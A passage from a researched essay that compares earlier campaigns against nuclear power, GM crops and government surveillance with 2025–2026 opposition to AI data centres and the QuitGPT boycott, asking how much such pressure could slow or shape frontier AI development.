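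Angela Merkel's government partly reversed the policy in 2010, extending the reactors' lives by twelve years on average. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, and within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough seats in Baden-Württemberg, the state that contains Wyhl, to lead its government for the first time. That summer parliament voted to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The utilities later received about €2.4 billion in compensation. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government kept the last three reactors open a few months longer, until 15 April 2023.

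Fukushima triggered Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power, but most countries with reactors kept them after the same accident. Germany already had a phase-out law to return to, a public hostile to nuclear power and a rising anti-nuclear party. Harrison's guess of 10 to 30 percentage points for the influence of protest looks low if one counts the earlier protests. Without them, the Greens might not have entered government and there might have been no phase-out agreement in 2000.

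### Whether closing the reactors made Germans safer

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, estimates the health effects of the reactor closures after Fukushima. The researchers used hourly power plant data and machine learning to model which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 working paper put the cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from air pollution that killed an estimated 1,100 people annually. The version published in 2022 gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths. Both versions conclude that the closures cost more than they saved.

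A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 15,000 years, with two disasters, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the eight German reactors that closed in 2011 would have had a disaster about once in 940 years. Even if each one killed 100,000 people, more than most estimates for Chernobyl, closing the reactors would save about 107 lives a year on average. That is a tenth of the working paper's estimate of deaths from pollution. The Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at about $190 billion in 2016, which is $0.2 billion a year when spread over 940 years.

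Two disasters are too few for a reliable rate, and an accident in Germany could affect many people because the country is densely populated. But German reactors had containment buildings, which Chernobyl lacked, and faced no tsunamis, so their risk may well have been below average. Closing them also did little to solve the waste problem, because Germany still needs a permanent store for the waste it already has.

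A better defence of the phase-out is that the politicians who wanted to close the reactors also subsidised wind and solar power, and without that political bargain Germany might have burned more coal for longer. The harm also shrinks as cleaner sources replace coal. This could reduce the estimate a good deal, but Germany could have built wind farms while keeping its existing reactors, and closed coal plants first.

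The movement therefore probably made a nuclear disaster in Germany less likely but led to a larger number of ordinary deaths. It resembles the hypothetical Campaign A, which was influential but opposed a technology unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Regulators' safety reforms after Three Mile Island, by contrast, could lower the risk of an accident while nuclear plants kept producing electricity.

### Opposition to AI data centres

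People who live near proposed data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026) also reports fears of blackouts. Some opponents dislike AI in general, but county boards rarely vote against a data centre out of fear that a superintelligent system will escape control.

Local governments acted first. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned data-centre construction for a year, and several counties in Indiana followed, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator said they had no power to impose one and threatened legal action.

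States then took up the idea. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a freeze on data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but it fell one House vote short of taking effect, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). By July the state had a one-year moratorium, and AI's supporters feared that it would embolden Democrats elsewhere (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). By December a stricter bill, which Dalban (2026) describes in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* as a set of stringent regulations, was on its way to the governor. Washington's governor backed tighter regulation that month but not the moratorium that environmental justice groups wanted (Sundberg, 2026,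 *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

The change was especially quick in New Mexico, where developers are building a 1,400-acre campus called Project Jupiter for Oracle and OpenAI. When four legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". In September Deb Haaland, the Democratic candidate for governor, adopted the idea. She has since won the election and promised to pause large new projects on her first day in office. A legislator who backed Project Jupiter early on now supports a moratorium too. One of the original sponsors, Micaela Lara Cadena, suspects that such late supporters want to weaken the rules that follow, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

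Her worry has some basis. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI and found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so less prominent campaigns may do worse.

State legislators have also become less eager to attract the industry. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, counts about 54 of 473 bills in the latest sessions (11%) that would offer or increase incentives, compared with 32% in his earlier set. Some governments now impose restrictions before any developer has applied, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), which includes Texas among the places where officials are working on electricity rules. A pause on grid connections, the approach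 associated with Texas, can stop a project that already has land and permits, though a developer that generates its own power may be able to avoid the pause.

### How much opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted figures. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports its figures for 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports those for the second quarter of 2026.

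| Period | Projects that opponents blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | – | about $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

For the third quarter, McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment came to a halt.

These totals count a project delayed by a few months the same as one that is never built. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed reports to people interested in the political risks of building, so it benefits if the risks look large. Projects also stall for other reasons. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, reports that analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the American capacity due in 2026 to be delayed or cancelled, mainly because developers couldn't get enough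 electrical equipment or power. A project that was short of equipment and also opposed by its neighbours could appear in both counts, and, as with the American reactors, nobody has worked out how much of the delay and cancellation opponents caused.

Satellite images give a better idea of what developers build. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports that developers started 8.4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity from July to September, down 28% from a record 11.7 GW in the previous quarter. The drop could have been an early effect of the opposition, but developers started another 4.6 GW in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. Governors or governors-elect in nine states have imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41% of planned US capacity.

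Most of the pledges would affect only projects that haven't begun. Developers already have 58 GW under construction, compared with 65 GW in operation, so capacity would almost double even if no more projects began. They began 38 GW in the past twelve months, up from roughly 19 GW in the twelve months before. If the nine states lost every new project and none moved elsewhere, starts would fall by 41% to about 22 GW a year, which is still more than the earlier 19 GW. This assumes that the nine states' share of new starts would match their 41% share of planned capacity, which is uncertain because companies announce far more than they build.

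### Slowing frontier training or moving it

Some of the projects would certainly move. Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026) quotes a site-selection consultant as saying of local restrictions that "they do limit where we are looking". A company can train a model in one state and sell it in all the others, so it has much more choice of location than a utility that must supply a particular region. October's largest construction starts included a 720-megawatt building in West Virginia for Anthropic and a 461-megawatt one in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI. A frontier developer needs only a few sites of that size, and if its project in one county is stopped, it can still look elsewhere.

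Moving still takes time. A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a two-year delay would more than double the wait, and in a fast-moving field the lost time may cost a company far more than the interest. If enough states closed at once, developers would have to compete for the remaining sites and power, and the largest training runs might be delayed. But data centres also serve customers, and a company short of computers could cut back on that service to protect its next model, in which case the shortage would slow the use of AI before it slowed the development of frontier models.

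A national moratorium on new AI data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would stop developers from moving projects to other states but give them a stronger reason to build abroad. Restrictions that apply only to new sites could help companies that already have large campuses, and whether that makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how careful those companies are.

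The opponents' motives also limit what they are likely to win. New Mexico's legislators are considering a pause of perhaps 18 months, followed by rules that would require data centre owners to pay for their own energy. Only a handful want a permanent ban. The sponsor of Maine's bill said the bill did not mean that the state had no place for data centres. An owner who pays the full electricity bill and uses little water could satisfy most of these critics and then train any model there.

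## Pressure through buyers: genetically modified crops

Losing customers is a harder problem for a company than losing a site, since a data-centre developer rejected by one county can try the next. European opponents of GM crops took advantage of this in the late 1990s. They had little direct influence over Monsanto, the American company that led the field, because it sold seed to farmers rather than products that shoppers could boycott. But shoppers bought food every week from supermarkets, which could easily do without GM ingredients.

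### How the pressure reached the seed companies

*Targeting capital*, by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro (2009), credits the British movement with effectively closing the country's market for GM food. It attributes this result to the structure of the food supply chain. Seed companies sell to farmers, who sell to grain handlers, who sell to food processors, who sell to retailers. Each depends on the next to buy, so when retailers refuse GM food, processors and grain handlers stop buying GM crops, and farmers stop ordering the seed.

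In *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, Mohorčich (2018) draws heavily on their work to find lessons for companies that grow meat from cells. Two decades of mergers had left Europe with a few large supermarket chains that competed fiercely, often on the quality of their food. Their size let them dictate ingredients to suppliers, and the competition made them nervous about their reputations. In *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, Levidow and Bijman (2002) point out that own-brand products added to the risk, since a shop takes the blame for what it sells under its own name.

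Dropping GM ingredients cost the supermarkets little. Processors could still buy ordinary soya and maize, and GM varieties mostly saved farmers money without making food taste better. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour and several other chains formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain, and they generally did not charge shoppers extra. They also agreed on common standards, which let them avoid competing over whose food was more thoroughly GM-free.

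Sainsbury's sold a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the alternatives. According to Levidow and Bijman, the paste drew no public criticism even after Monsanto's soya became a target. Sainsbury's still withdrew the paste in 1999, when it removed GM ingredients from all its own-brand food.

The pressure also crossed borders. Only 25% of Dutch people opposed GM food in 1999, one of the lowest figures in Europe. But when the largest Dutch retailers asked their suppliers to label GM ingredients, most suppliers changed their recipes instead. French chains took their non-GM policies into the Spanish shops they owned. Some farmers outside the EU avoided GM seed because they feared losing European customers.

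Animal feed was the big gap in buyers' pressure. Most soya and maize goes to animals, and keeping GM and ordinary grain apart is harder at that scale. Several British chains promised meat from animals on non-GM diets, but Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, the Co-op and Tesco dropped the requirement in July 2013, according to *Tell UK supermarkets what you think* (2013) from the campaign site GMWatch. European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya, so Europe has always avoided GM crops more in its own fields and listed food ingredients than in the crops it imports.

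### From the first shipments to the moratorium

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). Late that year, the first American harvest to include GM soya reached European ports, with GM and ordinary beans mixed. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

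BSE and Dolly served as trigger events (accidents, disclosures or scandals that suddenly raise attention to a risk), though neither had a logical connection with GM crops. BSE had discredited the officials who were now vouching for GM food, and campaigners increased their activity at the same time. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Mohorčich cites research by George Gaskell in which opposition rose with the amount of press coverage, whether or not it was hostile. Harrison, in his longer study of the GM protests, thinks the hostile tone mattered more.

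Governments began to act before most supermarkets did. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in early 1997, soon after the EU had approved it. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped sympathetic governments find scientific papers and experts, which those governments used to object to applications or ask for more data. One activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications were sketchy and easy to criticise. The requests for data accumulated until the approval system almost stopped working.

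Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. The other British chains followed by 1999. In *GM food was "foisted on consumers"*, Iceland's founder, Malcolm Walker, claims credit for keeping British food almost entirely GM-free ever since. He is not a neutral judge, though his company did move first.

The EU approved a GM crop in October 1998 and then stopped issuing approvals, though no law formally ordered it to. Some sources date this de facto moratorium to 1998. Others date it to June 1999, when five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block new approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission authorised imports of a GM sweetcorn, but in effect it continued for planting. The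 EU has since approved only one new GM crop for cultivation, a starch potato, in 2010, and a court annulled that approval three years later. Insect-resistant maize, which the EU approved in 1998, is the only GM crop that European farmers may grow.

Approvals stopped months before most of the supermarkets withdrew, so the supermarkets did not start the moratorium. Harrison thinks their withdrawal reinforced a trend that began with the national bans, by showing politicians that shoppers preferred conventional crops. This seems right. Harrison also guesses that protest raised the chance of a moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the supermarket campaign would account for only part of that increase. The campaigners also had help from elite allies, including Green parties in several governments, and from an approval process in which a few countries could hold up the rest.

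They managed this without huge crowds. Harrison found no demonstration against GM food in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups performed stunts, blocked ships and destroyed experimental crops, which made research more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could not sell.

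### How long the restraint lasted

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it accepted that the EU could require approval before sale. The ruling changed little on European farms. In 2015 the EU gave its members the right to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out of growing GM crops in all or part of their territory that year.

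The EU has loosened its rules for gene-edited plants, which scientists make by changing a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. Governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament adopted the law on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will be exempt from the GM rules. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and countries may still ban growing them. The law will apply two years after it enters into force.

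The campaign's influence is still visible in the exceptions to the lighter rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that, at Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce their own insecticide cannot qualify. Those were the main traits of the first GM crops. But for plants that do qualify, only the seed must be labelled, so a supermarket campaign will be harder to run because shoppers cannot identify the ingredients.

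### Why the American campaign won less

The movement against genetic engineering in farming began in the United States (Schurman and Munro, 2006, *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*), so the American campaign did not fail because it started late. It faced a less concentrated grocery industry. The four largest food retailers had 27% of grocery sales in the United States and more than 70% in Britain, according to *Reading Summaries (9): Anti-Genetic Engineering Movement in the U.S. and Britain* (2017), a blog post on *Targeting capital*. An American campaign therefore had to persuade many more companies to get the same effect. American retailers also competed more on price and convenience, and they tended to side with the biotechnology industry. By January 2000, corn growers and biscuit makers had joined forces to defend GM crops (Hord, 2000, Omaha World-Herald).

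American campaigners also had fewer chances to block GM food through regulation. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat GM food like any other food unless something about the product itself raised a concern. EU rules from 1990 required special approval for anything made by genetic engineering, and opponents could delay that approval. Federal agencies made the American decisions, and no state could block them as Austria or France could in Europe. The US had no Green party in government, and administrations of both main parties supported the industry. Americans also trusted their food regulators more than Europeans did, and had not had a crisis like BSE. In 1995, 73% of Americans supported GM technology.

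Schurman and Munro call the American movement's impact "negligible" in *Targeting capital*, but their later book describes some victories. Monsanto stopped selling GM potatoes in the United States and shelved its GM wheat before it reached the market, because food companies and farmers feared losing customers. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a review of that book, Messer stresses that some of those customers were in Europe and in developing countries. The potato also had a few dominant buyers at home. Restaurant and catering chains told farmers they were worried about campaigns against their french fries. The supply-chain explanation therefore also applies in the United States where buyers were concentrated or depended on exports. It applies much less to soya and maize, which mostly became animal feed, oil and syrup. By 2006 almost 90% of American soya was GM.

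The area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 185 million in 2016. Europe's campaign was influential but did not come close to stopping the technology.

### Whether GM crops were dangerous

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies for *Genetically Engineered Crops* and found no good evidence that GM food was less safe to eat than other food. The reviewers compared Americans with Europeans, who had eaten far less GM food, and found no differences in cancer, obesity, diabetes or other diseases that they could attribute to it. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2010 after more than 130 EU-funded research projects.

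Some scientists disagree. *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck et al., 2015) argues that there are too few long-term studies and that industry has paid for too many of them. The disease comparison is also fairly crude, since diets and health care differ between the two continents in many other ways. It could easily miss a small effect, though probably not a catastrophe.

The critics have better evidence on farming. Crops that survive the herbicide glyphosate led farmers to rely on it. Resistant weeds then spread, and farmers sprayed more in response. Charles Benbrook (2012), a long-standing critic of the industry, estimated that herbicide-tolerant crops increased herbicide use in the United States by 239 million kilograms between 1996 and 2011, while insect-resistant crops reduced insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Weight is a poor measure of harm, because some chemicals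 are far more toxic than others. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but American and European regulators disagreed.

Patents raise the question of who controls the seed. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a farmer could not grow new crops from patented soybeans without Monsanto's permission, and the seed industry has since become more concentrated. Seed patents are still disputed in Europe, where the European Parliament rejected limits on patents for gene-edited plants in June 2026. Modified genes also spread to neighbouring fields and wild relatives, which can ruin farmers who sell to organic or export markets. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice were found in American supplies and disrupted exports, and Bayer later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

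These harms are real, but none of them is a catastrophe. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues make the strongest case that GM crops could cause one. They argue that when a technology spreads around the world and could do irreversible harm, even a tiny chance of ruin is unacceptable, and a good record so far proves little. But conventional breeders also spread new plants around the world, often created by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals that alter many genes at random. The argument therefore needs a reason to think genetic engineering is especially likely to cause ruin, and the safety reviews give little support to that.

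### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

Restraint can also cause deaths. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, a GM rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in poor countries. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years over a decade in India alone.

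They assume that the rice was available from the early 2000s and that the government held it back because of the costs it associated with approval. They then calculate that those costs must have seemed to be at least $199 million a year, and treat that sum as an indication of the opponents' power. So they infer the opponents' influence from the delay and do not measure it separately.

The evidence that activists caused Golden Rice's early delays is weak. The original rice contained too little beta-carotene, and a much richer version appeared only in 2005. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover (2016), who studied the project in the Philippines, found little support for the claim that activists had stalled it. Breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as much as ordinary rice. Vitamin A capsules and fortified food could also have prevented some of the deaths from vitamin A deficiency.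 But opponents clearly caused a later delay. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, and an appeals court revoked the approval in 2024 after Greenpeace and a farmers' group petitioned against it.

If opponents were responsible for only a tenth of the delay in India, their share of the loss would be 140,000 life years. Europe's example influenced poorer countries, some of which feared losing their exports, though most of the opposition in India did not come through European supermarkets. To justify a loss this large, a campaigner would have to show that stopping GM crops prevented something worse, and there is little evidence that it did.

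The European campaign is good evidence that activists can defeat a rich industry without large crowds or a prior disaster from the technology. It isn't evidence that they reduced the risk of a catastrophe, or that the public can tell which technologies are dangerous. Sainsbury's only needed to know that its customers were worried about GM food, not whether its tomato paste was harmful. The same pressure would have worked about as well against a dangerous crop, provided that shops could replace it as cheaply. Harrison considers the safety concerns about AI more legitimate than those about GM crops, so a campaign with as much influence over AI could do far more good.

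### Buyers of AI

In 2023, Harrison gave three reasons to doubt that AI's customers have the same influence. AI companies were not building their models for short-term profit (OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022), so lost sales would not necessarily change their plans. AI is in too many products for people to avoid it easily. Many models are also free, and losing a free user may even save the company money. He thought customers might still win particular safety policies, just as public pressure helped persuade YouTube to change its recommendations in 2019.

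QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that began in early 2026, partly tested his doubts. Organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to US immigration authorities' use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The boycott grew sharply after OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that American uninstalls of the app rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13%.

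The organisers' totals are harder to interpret. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the largest total includes people who only pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. The last column below assumes, very generously, that every person counted had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription.

| Organisers' claim in early 2026 | People | Most OpenAI could have lost in a year |
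|---|---|---|
| Early pledges (TechRadar) | 17,000 | $4 million |
| Later pledges (Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*) | 700,000 | $168 million |
| Cancellations, pledges and shares (FOX 4) | 2.5 million | $600 million |

Even the middle figure comes close to the value of the Pentagon contract, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts at $200 million. A boycott of that size could matter to a company deciding whether to sign a similar contract. But nobody has independently verified the numbers, and 2.5 million people are less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. The jump in uninstalls is also hard to judge without knowing how many people normally delete the app.

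It matters more for catastrophic risk that many of the boycotters switched to Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. When European supermarkets replaced GM soya with ordinary soya, the seed companies lost the sale. The ChatGPT boycott instead moved customers from one frontier developer to another. That may reward a company for refusing certain contracts, but it does not slow the development of more powerful models, and most of the boycotters were not asking for a slowdown.

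The closest equivalents of the supermarkets are businesses that build AI into their own products and could refuse models from developers that ignore a safety standard. Nobody seems to have documented a large company doing this in 2025 or 2026 because of catastrophic risk. Refusing would hurt a company's business if every capable model came from a developer that failed the standard. It would do less harm if at least one developer of capable models met the standard, or if an older model did the job almost as well.

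## Disclosure, lawsuits and employee refusal: surveillance technology

European shoppers could turn against GM soya because they knew it had arrived, but people can't boycott, vote against or sue over a secret surveillance programme until somebody reveals it.

Two American lawsuits show how a disclosure can give plaintiffs the evidence they need to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) by 5 votes to 4, because Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs could not show that the agency would intercept their messages. Almost nobody could have shown this, because the NSA kept its targets secret. That June, The Guardian published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it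 could prove that the programme covered its calls. It sued within a week and eventually won.

Disclosure also gives legislators a specific programme to vote on and embarrasses companies that promised their customers privacy. But an agency that loses a programme can often keep the capability by renaming the programme, finding another legal basis for it or passing the work to someone else.

### The Clipper chip

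The White House itself announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, so nobody had to leak it. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls while still allowing the police to decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's unique key, and officers with a warrant could obtain both halves and listen. The government kept the encryption method secret. Use of the chip outside government was voluntary.

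A petition against the Clipper chip collected nearly 50,000 signatures, and 80% of Americans in a Time/CNN poll opposed the chip once they heard what it did. The government adopted it as a voluntary standard anyway in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw. Every encrypted message carried a block of data that identified the key police would need, and the receiving device verified the block with a 16-bit checksum. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so Blaze could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for a phone call but practical for stored data, and it let users strongly encrypt their data without the police being able to read it.

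A lack of buyers finally ended the Clipper chip by 1996. Foreign customers had no reason to want a phone that American police could tap, and other companies sold encryption without a government key. The government promoted the same idea for a while as "key recovery", offering easier export licences to companies that kept spare keys. It dropped most of its limits on encryption exports in 2000. Meanwhile the NSA looked for other ways to read encrypted communications. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, described a project costing about $250 million a year that included secretly weakening commercial encryption.

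The victory still had lasting value, because encryption without a government key is now standard in phones and messaging apps. The campaigners' contribution is harder to judge, since the chip might have sold badly even without a petition.

### Total Information Awareness

After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a project called Total Information Awareness (TIA) to search bank, travel, medical and communications records together for patterns that might reveal terrorists' plans. John Poindexter, whose 1990 conviction over the Iran-Contra affair had been overturned on appeal, ran the project. DARPA described it on its website, but few people noticed until newspapers wrote about it in November 2002.

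In January 2003 the Senate backed, without opposition, Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to limit the project. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May. In July senators revealed that Poindexter's office was also planning a market in which traders could bet on terrorist attacks, and he resigned. In September Congress closed the office and ended TIA's funding.

A classified part of the same budget kept funding some of the tools for use against foreigners. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two of TIA's main components had moved to a research unit at the NSA's headquarters under the code names Basketball and Topsail. DARPA's research on protecting the privacy of people in the databases ended when the office closed. While Congress debated TIA, a publicly known project, the NSA was already collecting Americans' phone records in bulk without the knowledge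 of most members of Congress.

### The Snowden disclosures

The phone records showed whom Americans called, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In the ACLU's case, a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had not authorised the agency to collect everyone's records just because a few might become relevant later.

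Section 215 was about to expire, so the agencies needed a new law and reformers could ask for limits on surveillance in return. The USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on 2 June 2015, banned bulk collection under that section. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those linked to a particular target. The law also required the government to publish significant rulings by the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance.

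The bulk programme stopped that November. Under the narrower programme that replaced it, the NSA still collected 534 million call records in 2017 from 40 targets. The agency then found that it had received records it had no right to, deleted its whole collection and stopped using the system by early 2019. The authority for the programme expired in 2020. An official report released in 2023 acknowledged that intelligence agencies were also buying large amounts of information about Americans from commercial data brokers.

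Ending bulk collection seems to have done little harm to security. In 2014 the government's privacy oversight board found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference. But Snowden also took many documents unrelated to Americans' phone records. The House intelligence committee said in 2016 that his leaks had done tremendous damage, though it published too little evidence for outsiders to judge.

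### City bans on face recognition

San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, before the technology had spread widely. According to Pi and colleagues, a coalition of 26 local organisations campaigned for the ban, and the city's supervisors passed it by 8 votes to 1. The supervisors also required public approval for any new surveillance tool. More than a dozen other cities followed. During the protests over George Floyd's death in 2020, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to American police, but specialist companies such as Clearview AI kept selling it.

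A city's ban binds only its own departments. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, and a lawsuit that year accused the department of evading the city's ban. New York's police had barred their own officers from using Clearview, but in June 2024 a fire marshal secretly ran a Clearview search for them to identify someone from a protest at Columbia University. A judge dismissed the resulting criminal case a year later.

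Some governments also loosened their rules, usually when voters were worried about crime. New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with looser rules after a year. San Francisco kept its ban, but in March 2024 voters weakened the related oversight by letting police adopt a surveillance tool and seek approval up to a year later. Most of the other bans seem to have survived. They ended routine use by those cities' own police, but some searches moved to other agencies and private camera owners.

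### The Church Committee and the 1978 law

Legislators and officials led the reforms of the 1970s, but they too needed disclosures. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Senator Frank Church led the inquiry.

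His committee could demand documents and testimony, so it learned far more than the burglars or Hersh had. It found that telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of international telegrams for 30 years, and that the FBI had tried to push Martin Luther King Jr. towards suicide. The inquiry led to permanent intelligence committees in Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which required agencies to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

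The government appears to have complied with FISA for 23 years, until President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the FISA court in October 2001. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year, and Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described a room in San Francisco where the NSA copied internet traffic. This time, disclosure led Congress to loosen the law rather than tighten it. In 2008 it added Section 702 to FISA, which legalised much of the surveillance, and gave the phone companies immunity, which ended dozens of lawsuits.

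Section 702 lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. It covers nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), and also collects messages from Americans in touch with those targets. Members of both parties have tried for almost two decades to require court approval before agencies search for an American's messages. They failed again in April 2026. The House passed a renewal with some other safeguards, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

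Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, a day after the House failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)). Collection continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and FISA lets agencies use it until it expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). The certification expires on 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

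Some senior Democrats wanted to renew the section before the new Congress met in January, probably by attaching it to a larger bill. By mid-November, they had not settled whether to use the annual defence bill. More than two dozen groups objected that attaching the renewal to a larger bill would avoid a separate vote on warrants, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

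The government is withholding a surveillance court ruling that would help critics of government surveillance. Journalists learned in 2026 that the court had criticised agencies for using filtering tools to search Americans' messages without logging the searches. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that audits miss all such searches, so the FBI's claim to be over 99% compliant means little. The article favours reform, but the FBI can't easily rebut it while the ruling stays secret.

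### Surveillance as a catastrophic risk

A nuclear war could kill 100 million people within days, whereas mass surveillance harms people mainly by helping a government control or punish them. It becomes catastrophic only if a repressive government takes power and the other safeguards fail. No American reform since 1978 has been tested under those conditions. The reforms also did nothing for people in countries where surveillance already supports severe repression, such as the Uyghurs in China. These cases are therefore much better evidence on how to restrain an agency than on how to avert a catastrophe.

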